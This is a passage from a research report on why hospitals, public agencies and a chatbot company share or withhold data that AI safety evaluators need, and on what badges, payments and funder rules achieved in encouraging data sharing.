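The interviewees wanted clear national guidelines and a single government body in charge of data sharing. One also suggested a scheme to compensate people whose data leak, which could reassure patients as well as hospitals. However, 11 of the 15 were academics or technology developers, who usually want data from hospitals. This gives them an interest in attributing hospitals' refusals to confusion, though they may be right.

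In other low- and middle-income countries, the obstacles are often more basic. Kaushik and colleagues reviewed 22 studies, 12 of them from Africa, and found unreliable internet connections, power cuts and handwritten records, sometimes in regional languages. Many of the studies covered ordinary electronic records systems and had little to do with AI. Still, a clinic whose records are on paper cannot send an evaluator a dataset, even with strong legal protection.

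Uncertainty persists in countries with more developed privacy law. *Data sharing in neurodegenerative disease research* (Bradshaw, Hughes and colleagues, 2023) reports that partners in European dementia projects lacked clear guidance on how research shared between public bodies and companies could comply with the GDPR. It also describes a heightened perception of privacy risk, so some of the caution may be greater than the actual risk warrants.

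Public agencies face a further limit because the law usually lets them collect records for a stated purpose, which may not include testing an AI system. Interviews offer little direct evidence on this. The government bodies in Youssef and colleagues' study mostly funded or coordinated sharing, and none of these studies covered an agency like Britain's Department for Work and Pensions. The best evidence comes from two English health programmes, care.data and Foresight, described below.

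### Trade secrets and bargaining

Bradshaw and colleagues give one of the few inside accounts of how companies handle data requests. They drew on experts from dementia projects in the Innovative Medicines Initiative, a European partnership between public bodies and the drug industry. Before sharing sensitive data with outsiders, a project may need approval from business, intellectual property and regulatory groups. When two consortia want to exchange data, every member may have to approve the contract. A survey of the projects found that the main obstacles to working together were long delays in agreeing terms and collecting signatures.

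This kind of delay can happen even when no one opposes the project. Each department can hold up a contract to protect the company from a loss, and few departments would gain from signing it quickly. The account concerns drug companies that had already joined a research partnership, so it offers little evidence of how an AI company or a bank would treat a request to test a model on its records.

Hospitals have commercial interests too. Interviewees told Stark and colleagues that providers might want to protect sensitive business information, including patents and revenue. Thai interviewees said that private hospitals saw records as an asset, and one academic said that departments of the same organisation withheld data from each other because they considered it valuable. The chief executive of a private company told Youssef and colleagues about pressure from investors to make money.

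Some American hospitals now want a share of what AI companies earn from their data. In *Hospitals are fueling AI innovation, should they own a piece of it?*, Metnick and Rozier-Byrd describe a lucrative market in de-identified records and advise hospitals to settle who owns the data, and any datasets derived from them, before a partnership begins. Both are lawyers at a firm with clients in the sector, so they have reason to recommend careful contracts. Still, their advice suggests that a hospital hoping to sell access to its records may not want to give that access away for a safety test, particularly if the model's developer could see the records and no longer need to buy them.

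Data holders can also withhold data to gain leverage in an unrelated dispute. In May 2026 the British Medical Association (BMA), the doctors' union, encouraged general practitioners (GPs, or family doctors) in England to stop disclosing patient information to outside organisations under data-sharing agreements. This was part of a month of collective action over a national contract that almost 17,000 GPs had voted to reject (Tonkin, 2026, *BMA urges GPs to withhold patient data*). A practice could have refused an evaluator's request for data that month because of the contract dispute.

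Taking a stated reason at face value is therefore risky. A more reliable test would be to remove the stated obstacle and see whether the holder then agrees to share the data. For instance, if a hospital cites privacy, an evaluator could offer to run the model on the hospital's own computers. None of the interview studies did anything like this.

### Staff time, and blame without reward

Even an evaluation that would benefit a hospital takes staff away from other work. The most recent evidence is about adopting AI tools, which raises some of the same problems as testing them. Goerss, Byskov and colleagues (2026) interviewed 55 people in Denmark, Sweden, Germany and Poland for *Requirements and key factors for the successful implementation of AI*. Hospitals often tried to protect clinicians' time by leaving them out of early decisions, then found the products didn't suit everyday work. People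 also feared putting effort into projects that would never reach routine use. One radiologist said trying a promising application sometimes meant "wasted working time" because the hospital couldn't afford it.

Legal, data protection and computer security staff strongly influenced these projects, but it was often unclear who was accountable for the result. Adoption commonly took many months and could take more than a year. The formal analysis covered 16 interviews and group discussions led by the team in Rostock, Germany, so the details may fit German hospitals best. Researchers at the other sites then compared the findings with their own interviews.

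Interviewees in Thailand also reported too little funding and too few trained staff, and none proposed a solution to the economic barriers. Cleaning data for someone else takes time that a scientist could spend on papers, and Bradshaw and colleagues say that academic systems of recognition and reward discourage researchers from sharing.

A data protection officer may face worse incentives. An officer who approves a request is likely to be blamed if the data leak, but if the officer refuses and an untested chatbot later harms patients, few people will trace the harm to the refusal. This is a plausible reading of the interviews, which describe both fear of liability and scattered responsibility, but no study here measured how hospitals reward or punish the people who decide. These studies also contain no comparable interview evidence for banks, benefits offices or chatbot companies.

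### Two hospitals that shared records with Google

The closest case to a safety evaluation comes from the Royal Free London hospital trust. In late 2015 and 2016, the trust worked with DeepMind, an AI company owned by Google, to test Streams, an app that warns clinicians when test results suggest that a patient's kidneys are failing. The trust gave DeepMind identifiable records of about 1.6 million patients for the test. Suleyman and King (2017), writing for DeepMind in *The Information Commissioner, the Royal Free, and what we’ve learned*, said the testing was meant to make sure the hospital could use the app safely.

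After a year-long investigation, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, ruled that the Royal Free hospital trust had broken data protection law and that patients would not reasonably have expected their records to be used for testing (*Royal Free*, 2017). According to Suleyman and King, the ICO was not satisfied that the testing had a legal basis. A hospital therefore can't assume that a good safety purpose makes a test lawful.

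The amount of data was also an issue in a later lawsuit, which a patient, Andrew Prismall, brought against Google and DeepMind on behalf of the people whose records the trust had shared. The Independent's *Google succeeds in bid to throw out medical records claim* reports his barrister's argument that the trust's kidney team was treating only 200 to 300 patients during the testing. On those figures, DeepMind received the records of at least 5,000 people for each patient in the team's care. An alert system needs to work for patients who aren't yet known to have kidney trouble, so the ratio alone doesn't prove that the transfer was excessive. However, a test on past cases could use a sample of a few thousand.

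The consequences were milder than a cautious hospital lawyer might have feared. The ICO could have fined the trust up to £500,000 but asked it to sign an undertaking to put things right. DeepMind replaced its original agreement with a more detailed contract and began publishing its contracts with hospitals. The trust commissioned an audit from the law firm Linklaters, which concluded that its current use of Streams was lawful. Royal Free London reports that in July 2019 the ICO had no outstanding concerns, and that the trust then signed new agreements to continue the work with Google. (The audit also pointed out that Streams used a simple decision tree and no AI.)

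Prismall's case failed too. A High Court judge threw it out, and the Court of Appeal dismissed his appeal in December 2024. 5 Essex Chambers' *End of the road for representative information law claims* (2025) concludes that the decision probably ends this kind of lawsuit, in which one person sues over data misuse on behalf of a large group. That should reassure British hospitals about mass lawsuits, though the maximum fine is now much higher than it was when the ICO investigated the Royal Free.

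A similar American case also ended in the holder's favour. In 2017 the University of Chicago and its medical centre began working with Google on models to predict medical events and reduce hospital readmissions. According to the trial judge's 2020 decision (Pallmeyer, *Memorandum Opinion and Order*), they gave Google de-identified records of every adult patient treated at the hospital from January 2010 to June 2016. Matt Dinerstein, an inpatient there in 2015, sued Google and the university for breach of contract, consumer fraud and invasion of privacy, among other things. His central worry, according to Morgan Lewis' *Privacy Class Action Against Google, University of Chicago Medical Center Rejected* (2023), was that Google could identify patients by combining the records with other data it held.

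Dinerstein did not get to prove this at trial because the judge dismissed the case. In July 2023 a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal because he lacked standing, according to the Illinois State Bar Association's *Dinerstein v. Google* (2023). Standing is the right to bring a case, and in federal court it requires an actual or imminent injury. The court therefore did not decide whether the university was entitled to share the records as it did. A future patient who can show that someone used shared records to identify them would have a stronger case.

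The university won the Chicago case, but it took four years, so the result would do little to reassure a legal department worried about the cost of defending a lawsuit. Metnick and Rozier-Byrd still cite past class actions over hospital data as evidence that partnerships with technology companies threaten a hospital's reputation.

### Two national programmes that lost doctors' support

In 2013 NHS England, which runs England's health service, announced care.data, a plan to combine GPs' records with hospital data in a single national database. In *Care.data and access to UK health records*, Presser, Hruskova and colleagues describe the legal conflict this created for GPs. A 2012 law allowed the authorities to demand the records, but the Data Protection Act required GPs to tell patients first. GPs learned in August 2013 that they had eight weeks to do this, and they had no extra money or staff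 for it. They could break the 2012 law by refusing to hand over the data, or the Data Protection Act by handing it over before telling patients. Some local GP committees considered a boycott.

NHS England then sent a leaflet to 26.5 million homes. It told patients they could opt out but included no form, and some copies arrived inside junk-food menus. In a poll of 860 adults, 29% remembered receiving it. In February 2014 the agency that would run the database admitted it had sold patient data to insurance companies, and NHS England postponed the programme.

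Audits that year made matters worse by showing that the agency had released data to 160 organisations, 56 of them private. A wider review of 3,059 releases between 2005 and 2013 found lapses in the controls. One research programme still had access to identifiable records in 2014 without legal authority. Around 700,000 patients asked the agency not to pass their data on, and it ignored their requests until April 2016, according to The Conversation.

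No GP records leaked from care.data, because the programme never collected any. NHS England's *Important information on data sharing opt out* (2015) confirmed in January 2015 that collection had not begun. In July 2016 a ministerial statement, the NHS's *Review of health and care data security and consent*, announced the programme's closure. A legal power to demand data had produced none because the doctors and patients affected did not trust the people using that power. An adviser to the programme, writing for Understanding Patient Data (2018), blamed poor communication, an unclear opt-out and weak governance.

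A 2014 law limited sharing to purposes that benefit health care, and the NHS launched a new national opt-out in 2018. These changes did not prevent a similar dispute over Foresight, an AI model designed to predict patients' future health.

NHS England's *Foresight AI case study* describes a model that researchers at two London universities were developing with de-identified data on about 57 million people. They trained it inside NHS England's secure research environment, the kind of procedure privacy experts often recommend. But GPs had supplied some of the data for Covid-19 research, and their representatives said they did not know anyone was training an AI model on it. The Royal College of General Practitioners called for an investigation into whether this went beyond the permitted purpose (RCGP, 2025). NHS England told Pulse, a magazine for GPs, that it had agreed to pause the project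 while its data protection officer carried out a review.

medConfidential (2025), a group founded by privacy campaigners to oppose care.data, complained to the ICO that NHS England could not show that it had met its own obligations. The group pointed out that the public register contained only a line from 2020, three years before the project began. The complaint is one side's account, and NHS England may have an answer to it. Even so, NHS England's web page still described Foresight as paused in July 2026, more than a year after the GPs objected.

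The GPs' complaint was about permission, which a secure environment does not provide. An evaluator who wanted to test someone else's model on the same Covid-19 data would also face the question of whether that use was permitted, even if the records never left the secure environment. The fear that data will be used beyond its permitted purpose may be the hardest of data holders' fears to relieve with technology.

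### A chatbot company's logs

Character.AI, whose users talk to AI companions, holds the kind of long personal conversations that a safety evaluator would want to study. It announced its bankruptcy in October 2026 after lawsuits over the deaths of minors who had used it. Its assets included users' chats, and in November TechSpot reported that 42 state attorneys general had objected to the sale of the chats (*42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats*, 2026).

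In early December a buyer won Character.ai's platform at auction for more than $32 million, subject to court approval. The company's announcement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), says that user data will move with the platform, except for the accounts and data of people under 18.

The states objected to a sale, and they might have taken a different view of a supervised safety test. But a chatbot company could reasonably conclude that officials will watch closely if it shares its users' conversations with anyone. The lawsuits give it another reason for caution, because conversations with children in distress are among the most useful for finding out whether a chatbot is dangerous, and a bereaved family's lawyer would ask to see them. The case contains no direct evidence that Character.AI ever refused an evaluator for this reason.

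### Sharing that made no news

All five cases are well known because somebody complained, so they leave out data sharing that caused no trouble. The National Academy of Medicine (2022) collected examples of organisations that do share health data, including the insurer Blue Cross Blue Shield of North Carolina and a partnership between the Mayo Clinic and Google. These examples have the opposite bias, because the Academy set out to describe arrangements that work.

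To estimate the risk of sharing, a hospital needs to know how many projects took place and how many of them went wrong. Famous cases show only some of the failures and leave the total number of projects unknown. The review of England's 3,059 releases comes closest to a full count, but Presser and colleagues report examples of lapses from it without giving a rate. Jackson and colleagues found that American hospitals share data with many kinds of organisation, often out of public view, so the number of projects there must be far larger than the number of lawsuits.

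A manager who judges the risk from headlines will probably overestimate the chance of a scandal. But looking only at how the cases ended could lead a manager to underestimate the risk. The Royal Free needed two years to satisfy the regulator after its ruling, and the University of Chicago spent four years in court before it won.

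## Controlled studies of badges, money and recognition

The leaders whom Youssef and colleagues interviewed thought that money and reputation would persuade more organisations to share data. Researchers have studied both rewards, but only among scientists who publish papers. Some journals offer badges to authors who share their data, and a university hospital in Berlin has paid departments whose researchers share theirs. These studies matter for AI evaluation because research teams control many useful medical datasets. But none tested a reward for a hospital, bank or benefits agency that opened its own records.

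### A randomised trial at BMJ Open

The study with the strongest design is *Did awarding badges increase data sharing in BMJ Open?* (Rowhani-Farid, Aldcroft and Barnett, 2020), a randomized trial at a general medical journal. The researchers offered some authors an Open Data Badge, a symbol showing readers that the data are open, if they put their data in a public online repository. Authors volunteered 202 papers. The researchers excluded 42 and randomly assigned the other 160 to two groups of 80. Both groups received an email about data sharing at the journal, but only one group's email offered the badge. Random assignment should have made the groups similar in other respects.

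The journal then rejected many of the papers, which left 57 in the badge group and 54 in the control group. The researchers counted data as shared only if they could download the file, open it and see that it contained data. Two papers in each group met this standard. The odds of sharing in the badge group were 0.9 times those in the control group, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.1 to 9.0.

An interval that wide is compatible with both a large increase and a large decrease in sharing. About 4% of the control group shared data. A true odds ratio of 9 would mean the badge raised that to about 26%, while a true odds ratio of 0.1 would mean it cut sharing to less than 1%.

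The trial was too small to settle the matter. The original target was 171 papers per group, which would have given a 90% chance of detecting a rise from 8% to 20%. Recruitment was slow, and 80 per group lowered that chance to 60%. With the 111 papers that remained in total, the same kind of calculation gives about 45%. The trial is better evidence against a very large effect, such as a rise from 4% to 39%, which would fall outside the interval.

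The team wanted to enrol authors without asking them individually, but an ethics committee required consent. The volunteers were probably keener on sharing than most authors, which makes the low rate in both groups more striking.

In each group, 56% of papers offered data on request. The researchers didn't send any requests, because these could have involved long ethics forms and fees. They therefore didn't confirm that the data were actually available, a problem that also affects sharing statements in clinical trial journals.

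### Larger effects in psychology and statistics

A much more encouraging result came from Psychological Science, which began offering badges in January 2014. In *Badges to Acknowledge Open Practices*, Kidwell, Lazarević and colleagues (2016) compared 838 of the journal's articles with 1,640 from four psychology journals without badges. The share of Psychological Science articles reporting open data rose from 1.5% in the first half of 2012 to 39.4% in the first half of 2015. In the comparison journals, the share averaged 3.3% before January 2014 and 2.1% afterwards.

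Kidwell and colleagues also checked whether the data were really there. The table covers articles that reported data at a website or repository.

| Articles | Number | Data available | Data complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four comparison journals | 37 | 15 | 6 |
| Psychological Science before badges | 10 | 9 | 2 |
| Psychological Science after badges, article had no badge | 18 | 14 | 7 |
| Psychological Science after badges, article had a badge | 46 | 46 | 38 |

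The perfect score for availability partly reflects the rules, since authors had to show editors that their data were in an open repository before they got a badge. Completeness is more informative. Among all the journal's empirical articles, the share with complete data at a website or repository rose from about 0.4% before badges to 14% afterwards. That is well below the 23% that reported open data over the same later period, but it is still a large increase. (The checkers judged completeness by inspection and did not rerun the analyses.)

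The effect was smaller at the journal Biostatistics. Since July 2009 it has marked papers with a D for available data, a C for available code, and an R if an editor has also tested the results for reproducibility. *Badges for sharing data and code at Biostatistics* (Rowhani-Farid and Barnett, 2018) compared 240 of its papers from 2006 to 2013 with 240 from Statistics in Medicine, which had no badges. It estimated that badges raised data sharing by 7.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 2 to 15. Few authors had shared data before, so this was almost a fourfold increase. Badges had no apparent effect on code sharing.

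Even the 7.6 points may not all be due to badges, because data sharing at Biostatistics was already rising before the journal introduced them. By the time of the study, 49 of the 76 Biostatistics papers that linked to data or code had broken links. The journal's editors said some material disappeared when the publisher changed platforms in 2017, so a paper can keep its badge after its data are gone. Assuming the broken links once worked lowers the estimate to 6.7 points, with an interval that reaches zero.

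### Why the results differ

The most serious objection to the Psychological Science result, which Rowhani-Farid and Barnett attribute to Hilda Bastian, is that the journal introduced four other measures alongside its badges in 2014. The comparison journals help rule out a trend across psychology, but they can't separate the effect of the badges from that of the other measures. Biostatistics has a similar problem, because it appointed an editor for reproducibility in 2006, three years before it introduced badges.

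Badges might also have attracted authors who would have shared their data anyway. Kidwell and colleagues considered this implausible. Psychological Science rejects about 93% of submissions, so they thought the pool of authors would have had to change a great deal in a short time. Many authors published in 2014 had also submitted their papers before the journal announced the badges. The timing argument is convincing for early 2014, when 12.8% of articles reported open data. It is weaker for 2015, because authors had known about the badges for a year. The high rejection rate could also support the rival explanation, since editors have plenty of room to favour papers with open data.

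Norms differ between fields too. By 2014 many psychologists worried that published results in their field did not hold up when others repeated the experiments, and sharing data was one proposed remedy. The journal Biostatistics introduced its badges five years earlier, when there was less pressure to share.

Some data are also easier to release. Psychologists usually collect their own data, while statisticians often reanalyse other people's and may have no right to publish them. Medical researchers have to protect patients. If researchers simply weigh the reward against the trouble of sharing, a reward as small as a badge should sway only those already close to sharing. A psychologist with anonymous reaction times from student volunteers may be close, but a doctor with patients' records probably isn't. This would explain why badges seemed to work best in psychology, but no study has tested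 it directly. Rowhani-Farid and colleagues had planned to check whether the effect at BMJ Open depended on the type of study, but dropped the idea because so few papers earned a badge. They also cite a 2017 analysis by Giofrè and colleagues, which found that the rise at Psychological Science stopped in 2016, as one would expect if most researchers with easily shared data had already responded.

Finally, the BMJ Open authors were offered a weaker version of the reward. Brian Nosek, who co-wrote the psychology study, told the trial's team that badges need a strong signal from the journal. Psychological Science displayed them on articles, on its website and in weekly emails, whereas the trial sent each author a single offer. Testing the stronger version would require randomly assigning whole journals to adopt badges, which would cost more and need the cooperation of many journals.

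Badges probably increase sharing where data are easy to release and the journal promotes the badges. For patient data, the only randomised evidence is a trial in which just four papers shared any data, so the effect could be zero or moderately large.

### Other rewards have hardly been studied

Researchers have tested almost no incentives for data sharing other than badges. Rowhani-Farid, Allen and Barnett (2017) searched five databases for *What incentives increase data sharing in health and medical research?* and found only one tested incentive in health research, the badge at the journal *Psychological Science*. They also found 85 opinion pieces.

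Eight years later, the evidence had changed little. *Open science interventions to improve reproducibility and replicability of research* (Dudda, Kormann and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 105 studies published up to August 2023. Nine examined rewards, all of them badges. Far more examined journal policies, including rules that require authors to share. Only six of the 105 studies were randomised. The review found no study of payments, authorship or promotion, though it may have missed some work on data sharing alone because it covered everything meant to make research easier to reproduce.

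In *Gaps between Open Science activities and actual recognition systems*, Grattarola, Shmagun and colleagues (2024) asked 230 people in 37 countries how they would like to be rewarded for open science, which includes sharing data. About 55% wanted it to count in evaluations or promotion, 21% wanted funding and 14% wanted awards or bonuses. About 85% said that their organisation offered no such reward. The survey spread through the researchers' own networks and mostly reached people who already supported open science, so the rewards they chose may differ from those that would change the behaviour of people who don't share.

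### Paying for open data in Berlin

The longest-running experiment with money began in 2019 at the Charité, Berlin's university hospital. German medical faculties distribute part of their state funding according to performance, usually measured by outside grants and citations. The Charité became the first to add open data. The Berlin Institute of Health set aside €100,000 each for the Charité and the Max Delbrück Center, a nearby laboratory for molecular medicine, according to its *BIH rewards open data in an effort to make science more verifiable*. About 3% of the Charité's papers from 2015 to 2017 had open data, compared with about 15% of the Max Delbrück Center's.

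Staff found eligible papers with ODDPub, a program that searches articles for statements about shared data, and then checked the results by hand. Researchers didn't have to apply, and *Improving the trustworthiness, usefulness, and ethics of biomedical research* describes the payment as automatic. The Charité's search found 96 papers in the first year. *Einführung von Open Data als zusätzlicher Indikator für die Leistungsorientierte Mittelvergabe* (Kip, Bobrov and colleagues, 2019) puts the hospital's extra budget at €120,000, higher than the institute's figure. Split equally, either sum would come to roughly €1,000 to €1,250 per paper. That might cover a few days of staff time, but not a legal review or preparing thousands of patients' records.

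The Helmholtz Open Science Office's *Indikatoren für Open Science* (2021) explains that the awards went to departments rather than directly to the people who had done the work, partly to help departments build up support for data sharing. A department could spend its award on a data manager, who might help later projects more than a small personal bonus would. But a junior scientist deciding whether to spend a week cleaning a dataset might never see the money.

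The share of Charité papers with fully open data rose from 3.0% in 2016 to 7.8% in 2021, according to *Workflow for detecting biomedical articles with underlying open and restricted-access datasets* (Iarkaeva, Nachev and Bobrov, 2024). A measure that also counts data under controlled access reached 8.3% in 2021.

These figures don't show that the payments caused the rise. There was no control group, and data sharing was becoming more common in biomedical research generally. The first payments were for papers from 2015 to 2017 (Bobrov, 2020, *FDM an der Charité*), so they rewarded decisions that authors had made before the scheme existed. Kip and colleagues acknowledged in 2019 that some researchers were already sharing data without the incentive. The hospital also ran workshops and offered researchers other help with data during the same years.

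A comparison with four Dutch university medical centres is suggestive at best. Iarkaeva and colleagues report that 5.2% of the Dutch papers had open or controlled-access data, compared with 8.3% of the Charité's. They believed the Charité's scheme was unique, so the Dutch centres probably had nothing like it. But the Dutch papers came from a study of PhD supervision and may have included more clinical research, where sharing is harder. The Charité's most popular repository in 2021 was for gene activity data, and its seven most popular specialist repositories all served genomics or the study of proteins, so a hospital could raise its rate by doing more laboratory work without sharing more patient records.

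The Charité stopped its payments in April 2024, according to the Berlin Institute of Health, which started a similar scheme for its own research groups in 2023 and still runs it. Comparing the two could eventually provide better evidence. If sharing fell among Charité researchers after the payments stopped but held steady in the institute's groups, that would suggest the money had mattered. Because the two sets of researchers differ, the comparison would also need to include how their sharing rates were changing before then.

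### Whether sensitive data can earn a reward

Rewards for fully open data are of little use to a team that holds identifiable patient records. The badges at BMJ Open and Psychological Science required data to be in a public repository, and at BMJ Open, data available only on application did not qualify.

The Berlin schemes came to take a broader view. In 2020 Bobrov still listed restricted access as an open question, but the screening of papers from 2021 counted it. The Berlin Institute of Health's rules for 2026 accept data under controlled access on several conditions:

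- The paper must describe how to apply, what the requirements are and who is responsible.
- Academic researchers from at least the European Economic Area must be able to apply.
- The holder may not demand co-authorship in return, and may charge no more than its expenses.
- Academic researchers must have deposited the data, not a drug company or other business.

A promise to supply data on request does not count. Many of the BMJ Open authors who made that offer would therefore have earned nothing in Berlin unless they had set up a proper procedure. This rule is useful because it rewards people for setting up a procedure that others can use to get the data.

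Only 1.0% of the Charité's 2021 papers had data under controlled access that met the criteria. Staff check that they can open a public dataset, but for a restricted one they check only that a defined access route exists, so a data holder could collect the reward and then turn down every applicant.

Another Berlin prize avoids this weakness by paying for reuse, which verifies that the data are available. *The QUEST 1,000 € Open Data Contributor Award*, from the Berlin Institute of Health, gives researchers €1,000 when someone else's publication makes substantial use of their dataset. Personal data under controlled access qualify if the researchers shared them through a repository with a defined procedure. An AI safety funder could do the same by paying a hospital once an outside evaluator has completed a test using its data.

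Such a funder would first have to change the rules, though, because the institute's main scheme pays only for data that support a published article, not for standalone datasets. A hospital that kept a test set private, as MedHELM's team does with some of its datasets, would earn nothing, even though it might have done what a safety evaluator needed.

### Citations and authorship

Academics often hear that sharing data will bring them more citations. When the Berlin payments began, Robert Preißner, the Charité's head of science IT, said in the Berlin Institute of Health's announcement that, in the experience of researchers there, papers are cited more often when their data are available. Authors who believed this would have a reason to share data without payment.

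But the announcement gives no figures. Even a clear difference in citations wouldn't show that sharing caused it, because authors choose whether to share. A well-funded laboratory, for example, may share data because it has a data manager and be cited because its director is famous. Statistical adjustment can reduce this problem but can't correct for differences that nobody measured. The gain in citations is also likely to be smaller for restricted data, because fewer people can use them.

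Data authorship would give credit more directly. Barbara Bierer, Mercè Crosas and Heather Pierce proposed in 2017 that later papers name the people who collected the data separately from those who did the new analysis. Data authors would get recognition without a say in the findings. Ordinary co-authorship makes data collectors responsible for conclusions they may disagree with and gives them some control over a study that may evaluate their work. AI evaluators would have particular reason to avoid this, because a hospital that co-authored the evaluation could press for kinder wording about its own mistakes. None of the reward studies in the 2017 and 2025 reviews tested whether data authorship persuades anyone to share.

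### Why such credit seldom helps win grants

Recognition matters most to scientists when it leads to a job or a grant. In *Reward systems for cohort data sharing*, Devriendt, Shabani and Borry (2023) asked members of 16 funding agencies how they treat data sharing when they award money. Agencies may ask about past sharing when a team seeks more money for a long-running cohort, a group of people whom researchers follow over time. Some interviewees said they would not ask a team proposing a new data collection, so a team that had refused every request for its last dataset could win money for the next one without mentioning the refusals.

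Applicants contribute to the problem. One foundation had asked them for years to list all their outputs but had received only lists of publications. Many agencies were introducing narrative CVs, in which researchers describe their achievements in prose and can include datasets, but some reviewers found these hard to compare and worried that their judgements would become more subjective. A public funder's representative said that reviewers would not know how to use a statement of who did what on a project.

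Funders also can't change academic careers by themselves. An interviewee from another foundation was frustrated that scientists still believed they needed a paper in Nature to get a grant, and blamed universities, which do the hiring, for not catching up. But in *German funders’ data sharing policies*, people from German research organisations thought funders could do a lot by paying for data management and favouring applicants with a record of sharing data.

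A single number would be quicker for reviewers to use than a narrative. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the country's main funder of medical research, has run a prize competition to design one, called the S-index, which would score researchers on how well they share data. The index would change behaviour only if committees used it to award grants or jobs. But nearly all the funders Devriendt and colleagues interviewed had signed a declaration against judging research by the journal it appears in, and many were reducing their use of numbers generally, though some would consider new measures of openness. Researchers could also game a crude index by splitting one dataset into ten.

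The choice of what to count would matter even more for sensitive data. An index based on public downloads would give a hospital researcher with confidential records a score near zero. Devriendt and colleagues suggest using the records of data access systems instead, which could show how often a holder approves requests, how long it takes and what kinds of applicant succeed. This would suit controlled access much better, and evaluators could use the same figures to decide which hospitals to approach. But they also warn that such a measure could penalise researchers for decisions they don't fully control. The scientist who collected the data, rather than the members of the hospital's access committee, could lose points if the committee rejected an evaluator.

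## What genomics researchers deposited after each change of rules

Badges and payments left scientists free to decide whether to share. In genomics, the study of an organism's whole DNA, funders made releasing data a condition of their money. The field's public databases also show what researchers deposited and when, which makes it easier to compare deposits with promises. This evidence is limited because several rules often changed within a few years of each other, and none was introduced at random.

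### The Bermuda Principles

The Human Genome Project, an international effort to read the three billion letters of human DNA, began in 1990. Until then, successful biologists held onto their data for as long as they could, as the computational biologist David Haussler recalls in UC Santa Cruz Genomics Institute's *The broken promise that undermines human genome research*. In February 1996, the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, brought about 50 scientists and administrators to Bermuda, where they agreed that large sequencing centres should put all their human DNA sequences in the public domain.

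The original wording of the Bermuda Principles, in the Human Genome Organisation's *Summary of Principles Agreed at the First International Strategy Meeting*, calls for release "as soon as possible". It adds that some centres would release longer stretches of sequence automatically every day, and that finished sequence would go to the public databases immediately. Many accounts, including *Bermuda's Legacy*, a legal history of the agreement, describe the principles more strictly, as a rule that centres had to release data within 24 hours. The Human Genome Project's funders wrote daily release into formal policies by early 1998, according to *The Bermuda Triangle*, a history of data sharing in the project.

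The idea came from John Sulston and Robert Waterston, who had shared data this way while sequencing a worm's genome. Others at the meeting disliked it. One participant said that many people were uncomfortable with "baring their soul on a nightly basis", because everyone would see the past fortnight's mistakes. Maynard Olson, a geneticist who favoured open data and had no wish to patent sequences, boycotted the meeting. He later argued that a laboratory needed more than 24 hours to find out whether its machine was working. Sulston responded by separating rough sequence from finished sequence. Each laboratory put its rough sequence on its own website as a "prerelease" that people could ignore, and only finished sequence went into the main databases.

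A few funders, chiefly the NIH and the Wellcome Trust, paid for most of the work, which gave them strong means of enforcement. Some scientists at the meeting wondered whether funders should end the grants of anyone who seriously failed to comply. *The Bermuda Triangle* puts more weight on shame and the threat of exclusion. Elbert Branscomb, who directed one of the American centres, called it "punishment by public humiliation". Waterston remembered that unreleased data didn't count towards the reference genome, so a laboratory that withheld its sequence got no credit for it.

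The second Bermuda meeting, in 1997, also tied how much sequence a centre could claim to how much it had already released. Centres used a public index to claim the regions they planned to sequence. According to HUGO's summary, a claim lasted at most a year, and a centre could claim only about three times as much sequence as it had released in the previous year.

A funder of AI evaluations could copy this by giving hospitals new money in proportion to the tests they had already hosted. But it would have much less power over hospitals than the project's funders had over the sequencing centres, which existed to produce sequence and depended on their money. Hospitals treat patients and can do without an evaluation grant. The centres also had little reason to worry about privacy, because the project did not publish the names of the people whose DNA it sequenced.

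### Who publishes first

Daily release created a new problem for the laboratories that complied, because anyone could download their sequence, analyse it and publish the interesting findings before they did. In January 2003 the Wellcome Trust held a meeting in Fort Lauderdale, Florida, to address this. Under the resulting agreement, funders would support certain large projects as resources for the whole community, producers would release data early and publish a description of their plans for it, and users would cite that description and let the producers publish the first full analysis.

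A 2009 workshop in Toronto extended this approach beyond DNA sequence to other large biological datasets, and asked producers to say in advance which analyses they wanted to reserve and for how long. Neither agreement had penalties of its own. They relied on journal editors and referees to notice when a user had tried to publish ahead of the producers, and a referee may not know which analyses a distant laboratory has reserved.

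The NIH came to rely on fixed periods instead. Under its 2008 policy for studies linking genes to disease, other researchers could analyse the data but not publish for up to 12 months, which gave contributors time to publish first. The broader Genomic Data Sharing Policy of 2014 replaced this with a delay before release. The NIH could hold human data back for up to six months after submission, and users could publish as soon as they received the data. Such a delay is much easier to enforce than a promise not to publish, because the NIH controls when the data are released.

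### What researchers deposited

The best-known measurements of data sharing in genomics concern microarrays, which record how active thousands of genes are in a sample. *Who Shares?* (Piwowar, 2011) used automated searches to find 11,603 articles from 2000 to 2009 whose authors had created microarray data. The main repositories held datasets for 25% of these articles. The proportion rose from under 5% in 2001 to 30–35% in 2007–2009, or about 45% after adjusting for datasets the searches missed. *Recall and bias of retrieving gene expression microarray datasets through PubMed identifiers* reports that Ochsner and colleagues manually checked 397 studies and found public data for 186 (47%).

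Those rates are much higher than the Charité's starting rate of 3%, but more than half of the authors still had not deposited their data several years after the rules changed. In 2000 the NIH had opened the Gene Expression Omnibus, a free repository built for these data, and a European counterpart, ArrayExpress, followed. In late 2002 Nature and some other leading journals began requiring an accession number, the identifier that a repository issues when it receives a dataset. In 2003 the NIH began requiring a data-sharing plan from applicants seeking $500,000 or more in a single year.

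Sharing rose after all three, so the rise alone can't show which of them caused it. Piwowar and Wendy Chapman tried to separate them in a 2010 pilot study of the same 397 articles. They estimated that the NIH requirement covered 19% of the studies, and found no sign that those researchers shared more than others. Authors in journals that required an accession number shared more often, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. In the larger 2011 analysis, sharing was more common in journals with strong policies and among authors who had shared before.

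These are correlations, and authors who are happy to share may choose journals that require it. Still, the difference between the two rules makes sense, because a plan only describes what a researcher intends to do, and in 2003 few people checked afterwards. An accession number is evidence that a repository has received something, and an editor can ask for it when the author has the most reason to comply. Neither rule could have worked without a repository to issue the number. Authors may also have wanted the extra citations, which *Data reuse and the open data citation advantage* later estimated at about 9%.

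Studies of cancer and of human subjects were among the least likely to have public data, which is the least encouraging finding for AI evaluators. *Mine, Yours, Ours?* (2012), a later audit by Nicola Milia and colleagues of 543 human genetic datasets from 2008 to 2011, found a similar pattern. Researchers had withheld about 22% of the datasets, and medical geneticists shared much less than researchers who studied human evolution or worked in forensics. When Milia's team emailed the researchers who had withheld data, fewer than a third responded positively.

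### Finding one person in pooled results

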